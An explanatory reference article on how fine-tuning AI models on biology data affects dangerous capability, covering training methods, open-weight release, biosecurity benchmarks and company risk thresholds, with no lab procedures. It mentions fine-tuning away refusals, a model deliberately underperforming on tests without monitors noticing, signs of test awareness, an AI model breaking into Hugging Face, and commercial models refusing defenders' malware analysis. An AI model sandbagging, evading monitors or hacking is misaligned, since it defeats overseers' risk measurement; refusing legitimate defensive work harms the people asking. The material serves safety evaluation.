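# Fine-tuning AI models on biology data and the risk of dangerous capability

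## What is fine-tuning, and why does it matter for biological risk?

Fine-tuning means training a finished AI model further on a smaller set of data or tasks to make it better at one kind of work. A law firm might fine-tune a general chatbot model on contracts, and a laboratory might fine-tune the same model on papers and measurements about cells and proteins. Fine-tuning on biology raises a safety question because the field is dual-use, meaning the same knowledge serves beneficial and harmful purposes. A model that explains infections better is more useful to a vaccine developer and perhaps also to someone who wants to start an outbreak. AI companies, academics and governments have begun running experiments to find out how much fine-tuning would help such a person and what, if anything, can be done about it. This reference reports their findings and leaves out the procedures.

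The dual-use problem is older than AI. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a National Academies committee report advising the US government, calls some experiments "exquisitely dual-use" because they could make a pathogen harder to counter but also help scientists develop countermeasures. The report adds that basic research moves in small steps, so it is very hard to tell beforehand which information deserves protection. Fine-tuning on biology can also aid medical research. In 2025, a language model from Google's Gemma family that had been further trained on biological data produced a new hypothesis about how cancer cells behave and pointed to a possible route for therapy. Any rule about fine-tuning on biology has to account for such work as well as for harmful uses.

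### How developers train a model

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages, the first of which is the largest.

In pretraining, a language model works through an enormous body of text and at each point predicts what comes next. The textbook objective fits on one line:

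$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the next word or fragment of a word, and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Over billions or trillions of examples, a model can only keep improving at this by picking up grammar, facts and some ability to reason. The result is a "base model", which continues text. It will write a plausible next clause for the opening of a lease, but it may well follow a question with three more questions. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

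Supervised fine-tuning comes next and is far cheaper. The developer collects pairs, each a request $x$ with a good answer $y$, and trains the model to give the good answers:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs. For legal drafting, $x$ might be "write a clause that lets the tenant sublet" and $y$ a clause that a lawyer wrote. After training on enough pairs, the model drafts clauses in the same style for requests that were not in its training data.

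Reinforcement learning does without the model answers. The model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) gives the usual objective, here in slightly simplified notation:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

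The term $r(x,y)$ is the score for attempt $y$ at task $x$. The rest is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of that penalty. Without it, a model can learn to produce strange outputs that happen to score well. The score may come from people's preferences between two answers, or from an automatic check where a task has a definite solution. In school algebra, for example, the model tries an equation many times, a program compares each result with the known solution, and training makes the lines of reasoning that led to the correct answer more probable.

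According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from this later training and from giving models more computing time per question, and less from making them larger. The National Academies also observe that the most competitive systems train on general data first and specialise afterwards. Fine-tuning is therefore a large part of how a model becomes good at a particular task.

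No term in the three formulas refers to a subject or a purpose, so the arithmetic is the same whether the training data covers leases, algebra or virology. It is also the same when the "good answer" in the training pair is a refusal such as "I can't help with that".

### Language models and biological models

Two kinds of AI model matter for biological risk. Language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, train mainly on text. They help with knowledge and planning by explaining papers, suggesting why an experiment failed and laying out the steps of a project. Biological models train mainly on biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predict or generate the same kind of data. AlphaFold, the best-known example, predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2 works with whole genomes. Some biological models learn as chatbots do, by predicting the next item in a sequence, with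 DNA letters in place of words.

Biological models depend more heavily on data than some other well-known AI systems do. The National Academies contrast them with systems for chess and Go, where the rules are fully known and a program can improve by playing against itself. Nobody knows all the rules of how a cell works, so a model has to infer them from measurements, and its capabilities depend heavily on which measurements it was trained on.

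CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a policy paper from a Washington think tank, assigns roughly one danger to each sort of model. In its account, language models could lower the informational barriers for people who lack training, while future biological design tools could help make agents more harmful than existing ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a 2026 brief from an association of AI companies, describes a similar pair of effects, lowering the barriers to entry and raising the ceiling of harm, but attributes both to the two technologies working together. A language model that can pick the right biological tool, prepare its input and interpret its output gives a beginner access to something that used to require a specialist. The same combination might also take a specialist further than before.

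There is some evidence that combining language models with biological tools works, at least in the early steps. RAND Corporation researchers tested seven language-model agents, meaning language models set up to carry out tasks with software, in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026). The agents could manage initial interactions with the tools, which is well short of designing anything dangerous, and the researchers call for targeted tests of design ability. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Transformer, in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, that he expects people to shift over the next few years towards putting their biology questions to an agent that calls up a suite of narrow tools.

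Fine-tuning also makes the two categories harder to separate, because a language model further trained on biological data belongs partly to both. A National Academies committee excluded general chatbots from its study but included scientific language models trained or fine-tuned on biological data.

### Willingness and ability

Fine-tuning can change which requests a model complies with or what it is able to do, and most confusion about the risk comes from failing to distinguish the two.

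Developers use fine-tuning to train a model to refuse requests it classes as harmful. During this training, refusing such requests earns a high score, and the weights shift to make refusals more likely. This need not erase anything the model learned in pretraining. The knowledge can remain largely intact, and later training can gradually remove the tendency to refuse. Later training can also add knowledge and skill that the model never had. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists both undoing the earlier safety training and training the model to perform better at the harmful task itself among the ways people may misuse downloadable models.

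A made-up example shows how easily a test can mix the two up. Suppose a model faces 100 biology questions, declines 60 of them and gets 20 of the remaining 40 right. Its score is 20 per cent. Someone fine-tunes it, it now declines nothing, and it gets 50 right. The score has more than doubled, and yet the model may know exactly as much biology as it did before, since it was already right on half of the questions it attempted. A refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions the model answered, gives 50 per cent both times. (Even this correction can mislead. The questions a model declines may be harder than the ones it answers, or easier.)

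Willingness and ability need separate tests. To measure willingness, a tester sends requests the model should decline and counts how many it answers. To measure ability, the tester has to get past refusals, which hide what the model can do, and then draw out its best performance. A developer who runs only the willingness test learns how the model behaves as released.

A model's willingness to help and its ability to help also need separate safeguards. Refusal training acts on willingness. A filter that screens requests and answers in effect does the same, although it sits outside the model and works without the model's cooperation. Neither removes any knowledge. A developer who wants to limit ability has to keep the knowledge from getting in, for instance by leaving selected material out of the pretraining data, or control who can get the model at all.

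Removing a model's refusals adds little risk if the model contains little dangerous knowledge, but if it contains a lot, the refusals were providing most of the protection. Fine-tuning that adds new abilities is a more open-ended concern, because the model's abilities can then exceed anything the original developer measured.

Most biological AI models have no refusals for fine-tuning to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. The risk from these tools therefore depends almost entirely on what they can do, and so on data and access.

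### Open and closed weights

The location of a model's weights affects who can fine-tune it and who can stop them. A closed or hosted model stays on computers that its developer controls, and users reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface. An open-weight model has trained weights that anyone can download, run and modify. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from open-source models in the proper sense, which also include the training data and code, though journalists and companies often use the terms interchangeably.

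Outsiders can fine-tune some closed models, because some companies sell fine-tuning as a service. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. The training runs on the company's systems, so the company can inspect the data, test the resulting model and cancel the customer's account. When people download a model's weights, they can fine-tune it on their own machines without the developer knowing.

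The same difference applies to ordinary use. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Anthropic, the company behind Claude, automatically screens requests to its models for signs of biological weapons work and can close accounts. A downloaded model comes with no such screening, and nobody can revoke access to it. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended one of them, Claude Fable 5. One day later, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of its model GLM-5.2. No order could have the same effect on GLM-5.2. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts off casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. A developer also can't make people install a safer version.

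Releasing open weights can still be worthwhile. Open weights let researchers examine a model directly, let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines, and let people without hundreds of millions of dollars adapt a model to a language that the big companies neglect. Refusals also get in the way of legitimate work. After an experimental OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial American models, but they refused to examine some of the malicious code. It used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Hall in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*.

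Hall also quotes the computer scientist Ion Stoica, who doubts that restricting American developers would achieve much once capable models are freely available from elsewhere. His argument concerns marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what is already available. It has some force, but it can justify every release in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up to a large one.

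The argument also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones, and the lag has been shrinking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence up to December 2025, put it at less than a year. In July 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) gave the common view as three to six months. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months for hacking skills, down from six to ten. The hacking figure may not apply to biology, but if it is roughly right, an ability that only hosted models have today, behind filters and account checks, will be available for download within a year.

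A company about to publish a model's weights has to test the model as it stands and also estimate what it could become after other people fine-tune it. OpenAI tried to make such an estimate for its gpt-oss models in 2025. Methods for making these estimates are new. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists 16 unsolved technical problems and describes research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

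## How is dangerous biological capability measured?

Testers check AI models for abilities that someone making a biological weapon would need, such as knowing the biology, working out why an experiment failed or running specialist software. They choose abilities they can test safely, because the only direct way to measure whether a model would help someone make a weapon is to let someone try. A high score is a warning only if lacking that ability holds back people who want to make a weapon.

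AI companies run many of these tests themselves. Others come from outside evaluators, especially SecureBio, which writes biology tests and runs them on new models, often before the public gets access.

### What the tests stand in for

Knowledge tests are the cheapest kind to run. A model answers a fixed set of difficult questions, and a program or another AI model marks the answers. The tester then compares the result with an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. The test is a proxy for whether the model can give the advice a well-read specialist could. Because testers can repeat it with every new model, it is also the easiest way to follow change over time. SecureBio keeps a public dashboard of such scores that spans more than three years and nine companies.

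Troubleshooting tests come closer to laboratory work. A model reads about a failed experiment and has to find the cause or suggest a fix. Biologists rely on a lot of tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. A beginner can download a protocol (the step-by-step instructions for an experiment), follow it exactly and still fail for a reason that no paper mentions. An experienced colleague would often spot the problem, and a troubleshooting test measures whether a model could do the same. It can't measure whether the beginner could carry out the advice.

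Some biology is done entirely on computers, so testers can have the model do the work instead of answering questions about it. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an AI agent tries to rebuild a biological model from published papers about it, which is work for a computational biologist. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a more ambitious exercise that Sequitur Research ran on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model. The model had to work through a simulated laboratory project that would take several weeks in a real laboratory. It designed the experiment, operated the instruments, dealt with mistakes and interpreted the data, all without human guidance once the run had started.

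Expert review is slow and expensive, but it can cover questions that have no answer key, such as whether a new idea would work. OpenAI gave two leading experts in pandemic science a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards and asked them to imitate an adversary who lacks specialist knowledge and is looking for dangerous ideas. According to the passage Turner quotes, they found the model weak at this because it struggled to combine known concepts into anything new. The finding rests on the judgment of two people, and OpenAI was trying the method for the first time. OpenAI has not published the details, saying that they could draw attention to harmful ideas.

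That secrecy helps to explain why most tests use harmless proxy questions. The answer key to an exam made of real weapons questions would be worth stealing, every grader and outside evaluator would have to see it, and nobody could publish enough of the exam for others to check the results. So the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and Sequitur's simulation used three benign organisms. This is reasonable because much of the technique is the same whether or not an organism is dangerous. But it also makes the results ambiguous, because the knowledge that earns a model a high score is also useful for legitimate biology.

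SecureBio has a separate test, BioTIER, for a model's willingness to answer. It measures how often the model refuses hazardous requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The score does not depend on whether the answers are correct.

### Three troubleshooting tests

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is SecureBio's flagship test. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and what to do when they fail. The second version, VCT-v2, dates from July 2026 and has 279 questions. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the release of the open-weight model Beam, notes that 172 of these questions require images, leaving 107 for a text-only test.

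Each question presents between four and ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and none of the others. The score is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{S}_i = S_i\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of questions, $S_i$ is the set of correct statements for question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model chose. The bracketed term is 1 if the two sets match exactly and 0 if they don't. There is no partial credit, so someone who judged five statements out of six correctly on every question would score zero. Guessing is nearly hopeless too: picking statements at random succeeds once in 16 tries with four statements and once in 1,024 with ten.

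Human experts score about 22 per cent on the full VCT and 21.1 per cent on the text-only part of the second version. The marking is harsh, and these scores, though low for specialists, are useful mainly for comparison with models marked in the same way.

ProtocolQA comes from FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, and began as a multiple-choice test. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its questions so that the model has to supply its own short answer, which is harder and closer to how a scientist would use a model. As OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains, each question takes a common published protocol, introduces a serious error, describes the result and asks for a fix. (A system card is the report that a company publishes on a new model's tests and safeguards.)

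ProtocolQA's original protocols are public, so a model may have memorized the correct versions. OpenAI built TroubleshootingBench to avoid this problem. Scientists with doctorates in virology, genetics, microbiology or protein engineering wrote down protocols they had personally used. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps. They wrote three questions for each protocol about things that could go wrong, and other experts reviewed the questions. The finished test has 156 questions on 52 protocols.

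OpenAI uses both tests to compare a model further trained on biology with the general model it started from. For that comparison, the general model's score matters more than any human's. A human baseline is needed to judge whether a model could replace an expert's advice. OpenAI was still running both tests in October 2026, when it published the *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* on its newest biology model.

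### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before the public did. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published on 2 December, describes tests of several versions of the model that differed only in their safeguards. One had OpenAI's biology filters switched off, and another had neither filters nor trained refusals. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio decided how to run the tests.

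The first version with the filters off scored about 61 per cent on both the original VCT and VCT-v2, nearly three times the expert baseline of 21.6 per cent and roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September. The model's results on SecureBio's other knowledge tests were mixed. For the last three tests in the table below, the sizes and expert scores are Reflection AI's figures for the text-only releases.

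| Test | Subject | Questions | Human comparison | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Virology methods and troubleshooting | 279 in version 2 | Experts score about 22% | About 3 points higher, at about 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with human pathogens | 100 | 31% beats the median expert | Modestly higher |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge | 200 | 33% beats the median expert | Lower |
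| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 96 | 14% beats the average PhD-level biologist | Lower |

GPT-6.2 Astra scored far above the experts on all four tests, but it did better than its predecessor in only two subjects and worse in the other two. SecureBio concluded that the model showed no distinct step change in biology. On ReproBAIT, which tests the ability to rebuild published biological models, the version without safeguards scored between 78 and 107 per cent depending on the task. Scores above 100 per cent mean that it did better than the published original.

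A three-point gain on the virology test is hard to interpret. With 279 questions and a score of 61 per cent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.61 \times 0.39}{279}} \approx 0.029$$

or about three points. In other words, a different but equally good set of virology questions could easily have moved the score by that much. (The comparison between two models is somewhat firmer than this, because both faced the same questions.) SecureBio's own chart gives a similar impression. Its four versions of GPT-6.2 Astra share the same underlying model, and their VCT scores run from about 59 to 62 per cent.

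The gap between models and experts is much too large for this sort of noise to matter, and open-weight models outscore experts too. Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, including its own, on the 107 text-only virology questions. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 led with 56.4 per cent, and Beam scored 52 per cent. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all 13 scored well above the expert comparison, with results from 48 to 61 per cent. These scores are only roughly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's, because the question sets differ and Reflection AI counted refusals as wrong answers. Even so, anyone fine-tuning a model on biology can start from an open-weight model that already outscores specialists on these tests.

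### Correcting for refusals

SecureBio's figures are corrected for refusals, so they often overestimate the help a member of the public would get from the model with all the safeguards on. In a study of fine-tuning, the same correction can shrink an apparent gain to almost nothing, but the size of the reduction depends on an assumption about the refused questions.

Suppose a hypothetical model refuses 50 of the 100 questions on a test and gets 60 per cent of the other 50 right, so it has 30 correct answers and a raw score of 30 per cent. After being fine-tuned on biology, it answers every question and gets 63 right, which raises its raw score by 33 points.

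The refusal-corrected score, which counts only the questions a model answered, rose from 60 to 63 per cent. If the original model would have done equally well on the questions it refused, 30 points of the 33-point rise in the uncorrected score come from the model's new willingness to answer, and only 3 need to come from new ability.

Everything depends on that "if". Write $r$ for the share of questions refused, $a$ for the accuracy on the questions answered and $q$ for the accuracy the model would have had on the refused ones. Its real ability before fine-tuning was then

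$$(1-r)\,a + r\,q$$

With $r = 0.5$ and $a = 0.6$, the answer changes a good deal with $q$:

| Accuracy the model would have had on the refused questions | Real ability before fine-tuning | Change due to fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | +13 points |
| 60% | 60% | +3 points |
| 66% | 63% | none |
| 80% | 70% | −7 points |

There is no strong reason to expect $q$ to equal $a$. The questions a model is most likely to flag as dangerous may be more specialised than the rest, or they may concern famous topics that textbooks cover well. Reflection AI warns of a related problem in comparing models on World-Class Biology: each model refuses different questions, so their corrected scores may be based on different sets of questions. In its tests the effect was small. Beam refused 4.9 per cent of the time, and excluding those refusals raised its score from 37.9 to 39.8 per cent, moving it from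 eighth place to sixth.

A tester with enough access can avoid guessing at $q$ by testing a version of the original model that never learned to refuse, or by comparing the two models only on the 50 questions that both answered. If the fine-tuned model also gets 60 per cent of those right, it shows no improvement on them, regardless of its total score.

### Contamination, saturation and under-elicitation

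A score is contaminated if the model was trained on the test questions or the documents behind them. The model may then reproduce an answer that it could not have worked out. Fine-tuning on biology papers makes this more likely, because the training data may include the papers that the test questions came from. A large gain on a public test such as ProtocolQA and a small one on an unpublished test such as TroubleshootingBench would suggest that the model had memorized answers. The distinction matters less to a person seeking help, because a memorized fix works as well as a reasoned one if their problem is the one in the paper.

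A model can also score well by exploiting patterns in how the questions are written, such as a tendency for correct statements to be longer. SecureBio designed VCT-v2 to be more resistant to such shortcuts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on both versions, which suggests that shortcuts did not account for much of its score on the older one.

A test is saturated when the best models score so close to the top that it can no longer distinguish between them. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, ran 27 models from November 2022 to April 2025 on eight biology tests, ten times each. The best score on the text-only virology questions more than quadrupled over that period, and OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists. On three of the eight tests, the best models outscored the experts without using tools. ProtocolQA was not one of the three,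 although scores on it had more than doubled. A SecureBio researcher later said in a talk, *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, that many biology tests were "pretty much saturated".

The most valuable result a cheap test can give is a low score, which is good evidence of safety because a model that fails basic troubleshooting questions is unlikely to be much help to a would-be attacker. A high score is weaker evidence of danger, because an attacker needs many things besides correct answers. Once every leading model scores high, the test no longer provides reassurance, and it doesn't prove much about danger either. A score of 61 per cent on the VCT leaves room to separate good models from better ones, but for some time the test has been unable to rule out expert-level virology advice.

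Harder exams are only a partial remedy, because experts still have to write the questions and other experts have to check them. SecureBio's *When AI outgrows our best scientists* therefore lists testing an AI that exceeds all human experts among the field's most pressing problems. One solution is to take the answers from experiments. OpenAI's Bio-Probe, which Turner describes, uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates how likely the experiment is to support the hypothesis. No expert has to know the answer in advance, and the model can't have read it anywhere. But with only 21 results, a few lucky predictions would change the score considerably.

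Under-elicitation occurs when testers do too little to bring out the most a model can do, which makes the model look safer than it is. Even a small formatting problem can lower scores. Reflection AI told models to give their answers in a format that contained a dollar sign as a placeholder. Some models copied the sign into their answers, and the marking program would have treated clear answers as missing if the testers had not removed it. Limiting a model's computing can also lower its scores. OpenAI tests one version of GPT-5.5 with roughly ten times as much computing per question as the standard version, and expects it to score higher in some areas. SecureBio asks developers for versions without filters or safety training to see what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

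A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when testers told the model to do badly on tests, it could do so without its monitors noticing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the newer model more often shows signs of knowing that it is in a test. Mowshowitz worries that something like deliberate underperformance may therefore have affected its biology results, some of which fell slightly, though nobody has shown that it did.

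In a study of fine-tuning, careless elicitation can make fine-tuning look more powerful than it was, if testers get too little out of the original model, or harmless, if they get too little out of the fine-tuned one. Testers need to put equal effort into both models, and readers need to know what that effort was, but companies have not always told them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared three company reports from spring 2025 with a published standard for describing such tests. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for ProtocolQA, at least in part. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro met no more than 5 of 19 for any test, and Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 met no more than 11 of 23.

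### From scores to thresholds

Companies use these results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which their own policies require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for biology and chemistry. In the version published in April 2025, High means that a model could meaningfully help a novice with only a basic relevant background create a known biological or chemical threat. Critical means that a model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention if connected to the right equipment.

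Anthropic calls its levels CB-1 and CB-2, for "chemical and biological". In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes a CB-1 model as one that could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A CB-2 model could functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. Both Anthropic's and OpenAI's scales place help for beginners with known threats on the lower level and new threats on the upper one. OpenAI's upper level also covers a model that needs no expert at all.

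Both companies place their newest models on the lower level. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller sibling GPT-6.2 Sol as High in biology in November 2026, but not as Critical. Anthropic decided in the same month that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. (Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2, with looser restrictions on biology and computer security.)

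The lower level no longer distinguishes between the leading models, and companies assigned it to them partly as a precaution. In its *ChatGPT agent* system card of July 2025, OpenAI treated the product as High although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition. The test can rule danger out but cannot establish it, so a developer is sensible to assume the worse case and add the safeguards once the test no longer rules danger out.

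The question now is whether models reach the upper level, Critical, and there is less evidence on that. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate set of tests for Critical, on which Mowshowitz sees a small net improvement over the previous model. For some tests, OpenAI decides in advance what score would be concerning. In one, described in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model has to pick out the one working protein among five similar designs. OpenAI sets the threshold for concern at 50 per cent correct because errors compound over many steps. A ten-step project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts if each step works half the time, and about once in three if each step works nine times in ten. Other tests have no such threshold. For example, OpenAI has not decided what result in Sequitur's simulated laboratory would be concerning.

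Anthropic relies more on people. The contents of its report on Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, list several automated tests under CB-1 and one under CB-2, alongside expert review and trials with human participants. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that the case for keeping that model below CB-2 rested mostly on its failures in such human-run exercises, where it showed poor strategic judgement and gave badly calibrated technical advice.

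The judgement has also become harder to make. Anthropic called its decision on Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and thought that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold "with some uncertainty". For Mythos 5.2, expert teams worked on proxy projects, including one on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria and not people. No team's plan has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged how new an idea was. However, graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

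Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with Anthropic's decision but objects that the company has not made clear what higher number would have changed it. This is a good objection because if a company decides whether results are high enough only after seeing them, each model can look like a small step from the one before, and outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold has changed.

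Thresholds this broad also show little about the effect of fine-tuning. OpenAI made GPT-Rosalind-5.5 by training GPT-5.5 further on biology, and it rated both models High but not Critical. A model can become considerably better at biology and stay at the same level, so the effect of the extra training is visible only in the individual scores.

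## Does training on ordinary biology data also raise dangerous capability?

Comparing GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5, the general model it came from, is an unusually direct way to check whether training a model for ordinary research also makes it more dangerous. When OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to approved organisations in June 2026, it published both models' scores on research tasks and on the tests it uses to track biological risk.

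### Gains on research tasks

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 beat GPT-5.5 on all four sets of research tasks, though by quite different margins.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicinal chemistry | Predict how possible drugs will behave and decide how to improve them | 25.1% | 27.5% | 2.4 |
| Genomics | Plan and carry out long analyses of genetic data | 20.4% | 21.6% | 1.2 |
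| LifeSciBench | Answer open-ended requests from working scientists | 58.8% | 63.4% | 4.6 |
| Labwork Bench | Work out how a change to a laboratory protocol affects the result | 55.8% | 63.2% | 7.4 |

The largest gain was on Labwork Bench, which draws on protocols that scientists actually use. OpenAI has kept the data private, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gain. The genomics score barely moved, but according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, the new model used 31 per cent fewer tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) on those tasks. Part of the benefit of the extra training was therefore greater efficiency rather than better answers.

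LifeSciBench has 750 tasks, written by 173 scientists, and each task is marked against about 25 criteria on average. OpenAI has published two different pairs of scores for the test. The figures in the table are probably average marks, with partial credit, although OpenAI labels them as pass rates. *Introducing LifeSciBench* (OpenAI, 2026) counts a task as passed only if the answer earns at least 70 per cent of the marks. On that measure, GPT-5.5 passed 25.7 per cent of the tasks and GPT-Rosalind passed 36.1 per cent.

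So the same training produced a gain of 4.6 points or 10.4 points, depending on the measure. A pass mark can magnify a small improvement. Raising an answer from 68 to 72 per cent of the marks adds only four points to the average for that task but turns a fail into a pass.

The improvement was also uneven. The pass rate rose from 36.8 to 57.7 per cent on tasks about turning laboratory findings into treatments. On tasks that ask for a DNA construct (a piece of DNA assembled for an experiment), GPT-Rosalind passed 27.3 per cent, barely more than GPT-5.5. It passed only 14.8 per cent of tasks with a numerical answer. OpenAI points out that strict marking may account for some of these low scores, since a small slip makes an exact answer wrong, though a laboratory needs the exact answer too. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind failed more than four times in five but still earned at least half the marks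 on average.

OpenAI's first model in the series, released in April 2026, had a similarly mixed record. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) that the model beat GPT-5.4, its general model at the time, on 6 of the 11 tasks in LABBench2, a public test of research skills, but had no advantage on the other five. OpenAI and Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, also gave the model unpublished RNA sequences and asked it to predict what they do. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts. When the model was asked to write new sequences, the best of ten ranked around the 84th percentile. Taking the best of ten somewhat overstates the model's typical performance, and because the comparison is with people, it doesn't show how much the extra training contributed.

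### Results on the risk tests

OpenAI rated both models High but not Critical. It ran them on six tests related to biological risk and also reported results for GPT-5.5 Pro, the version of GPT-5.5 that uses roughly ten times as much computing per question. The last column of the table gives human scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the levels at which OpenAI would consider a result significant.

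| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (published protocols) | 37.3% | 36.4% | 36.7% | Expert consensus: 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench (unpublished protocols) | 44.1% | 53.3% | 49.6% | 80th percentile of 12 experts: 36.4% |
| Biorisk knowledge | 78.3% | 81.1% | 81.7% | Expert consensus: 80% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% | Median expert: 22.1% |
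| Picking out a working protein | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.0% | Level of concern: 50% |
| DNA design | 13.8% | 13.6% | 16.5% | Significant ability: 80% |

GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored lower than GPT-5.5 on three of the six tests in OpenAI's published results, although OpenAI writes that it met or exceeded GPT-5.5 on every test except virology. Two of the differences are trivial, amounting to one question out of 108 on ProtocolQA and one task out of 550 on DNA design. The virology score fell by 2.5 points, or about nine questions if OpenAI used the same 350 that it lists for GPT-5.5. With that many questions, the standard error of a single score near 50 per cent is about 2.7 points, so the drop is poor evidence that the model got worse at virology, and there is no sign that it got better.

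GPT-Rosalind-5.5 did no better than chance on the protein problems, even though the score rose almost eightfold. The model has to identify which of five designs work without being told how many do. Tossing a coin for each design would give exactly the right set once in 32 tries, or 3.1 per cent of the time. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 got the same score with four attempts at each problem.

The biorisk knowledge test is a multiple-choice test that covers all stages of creating a biological threat and focuses on tacit knowledge. The extra training raised the model's score by only 2.8 points, which was enough to take it past the expert baseline of 80 per cent. GPT-5.5 Pro had already passed that baseline without any extra biology training.

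TroubleshootingBench is the one test with a substantial gain. The score rose by 9.2 points, or about 14 of the 156 questions, which is more than any gain in the table of research tasks. If the two models had faced separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.533 \times 0.467}{156} + \frac{0.441 \times 0.559}{156}} \approx 0.056$$

or 5.6 points, and a gain of 9.2 points would be suggestive but no more. Both models faced the same questions, which makes the comparison firmer. On the other hand, the questions come in groups of three about the same protocol, so they contain less independent information than their number suggests. The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

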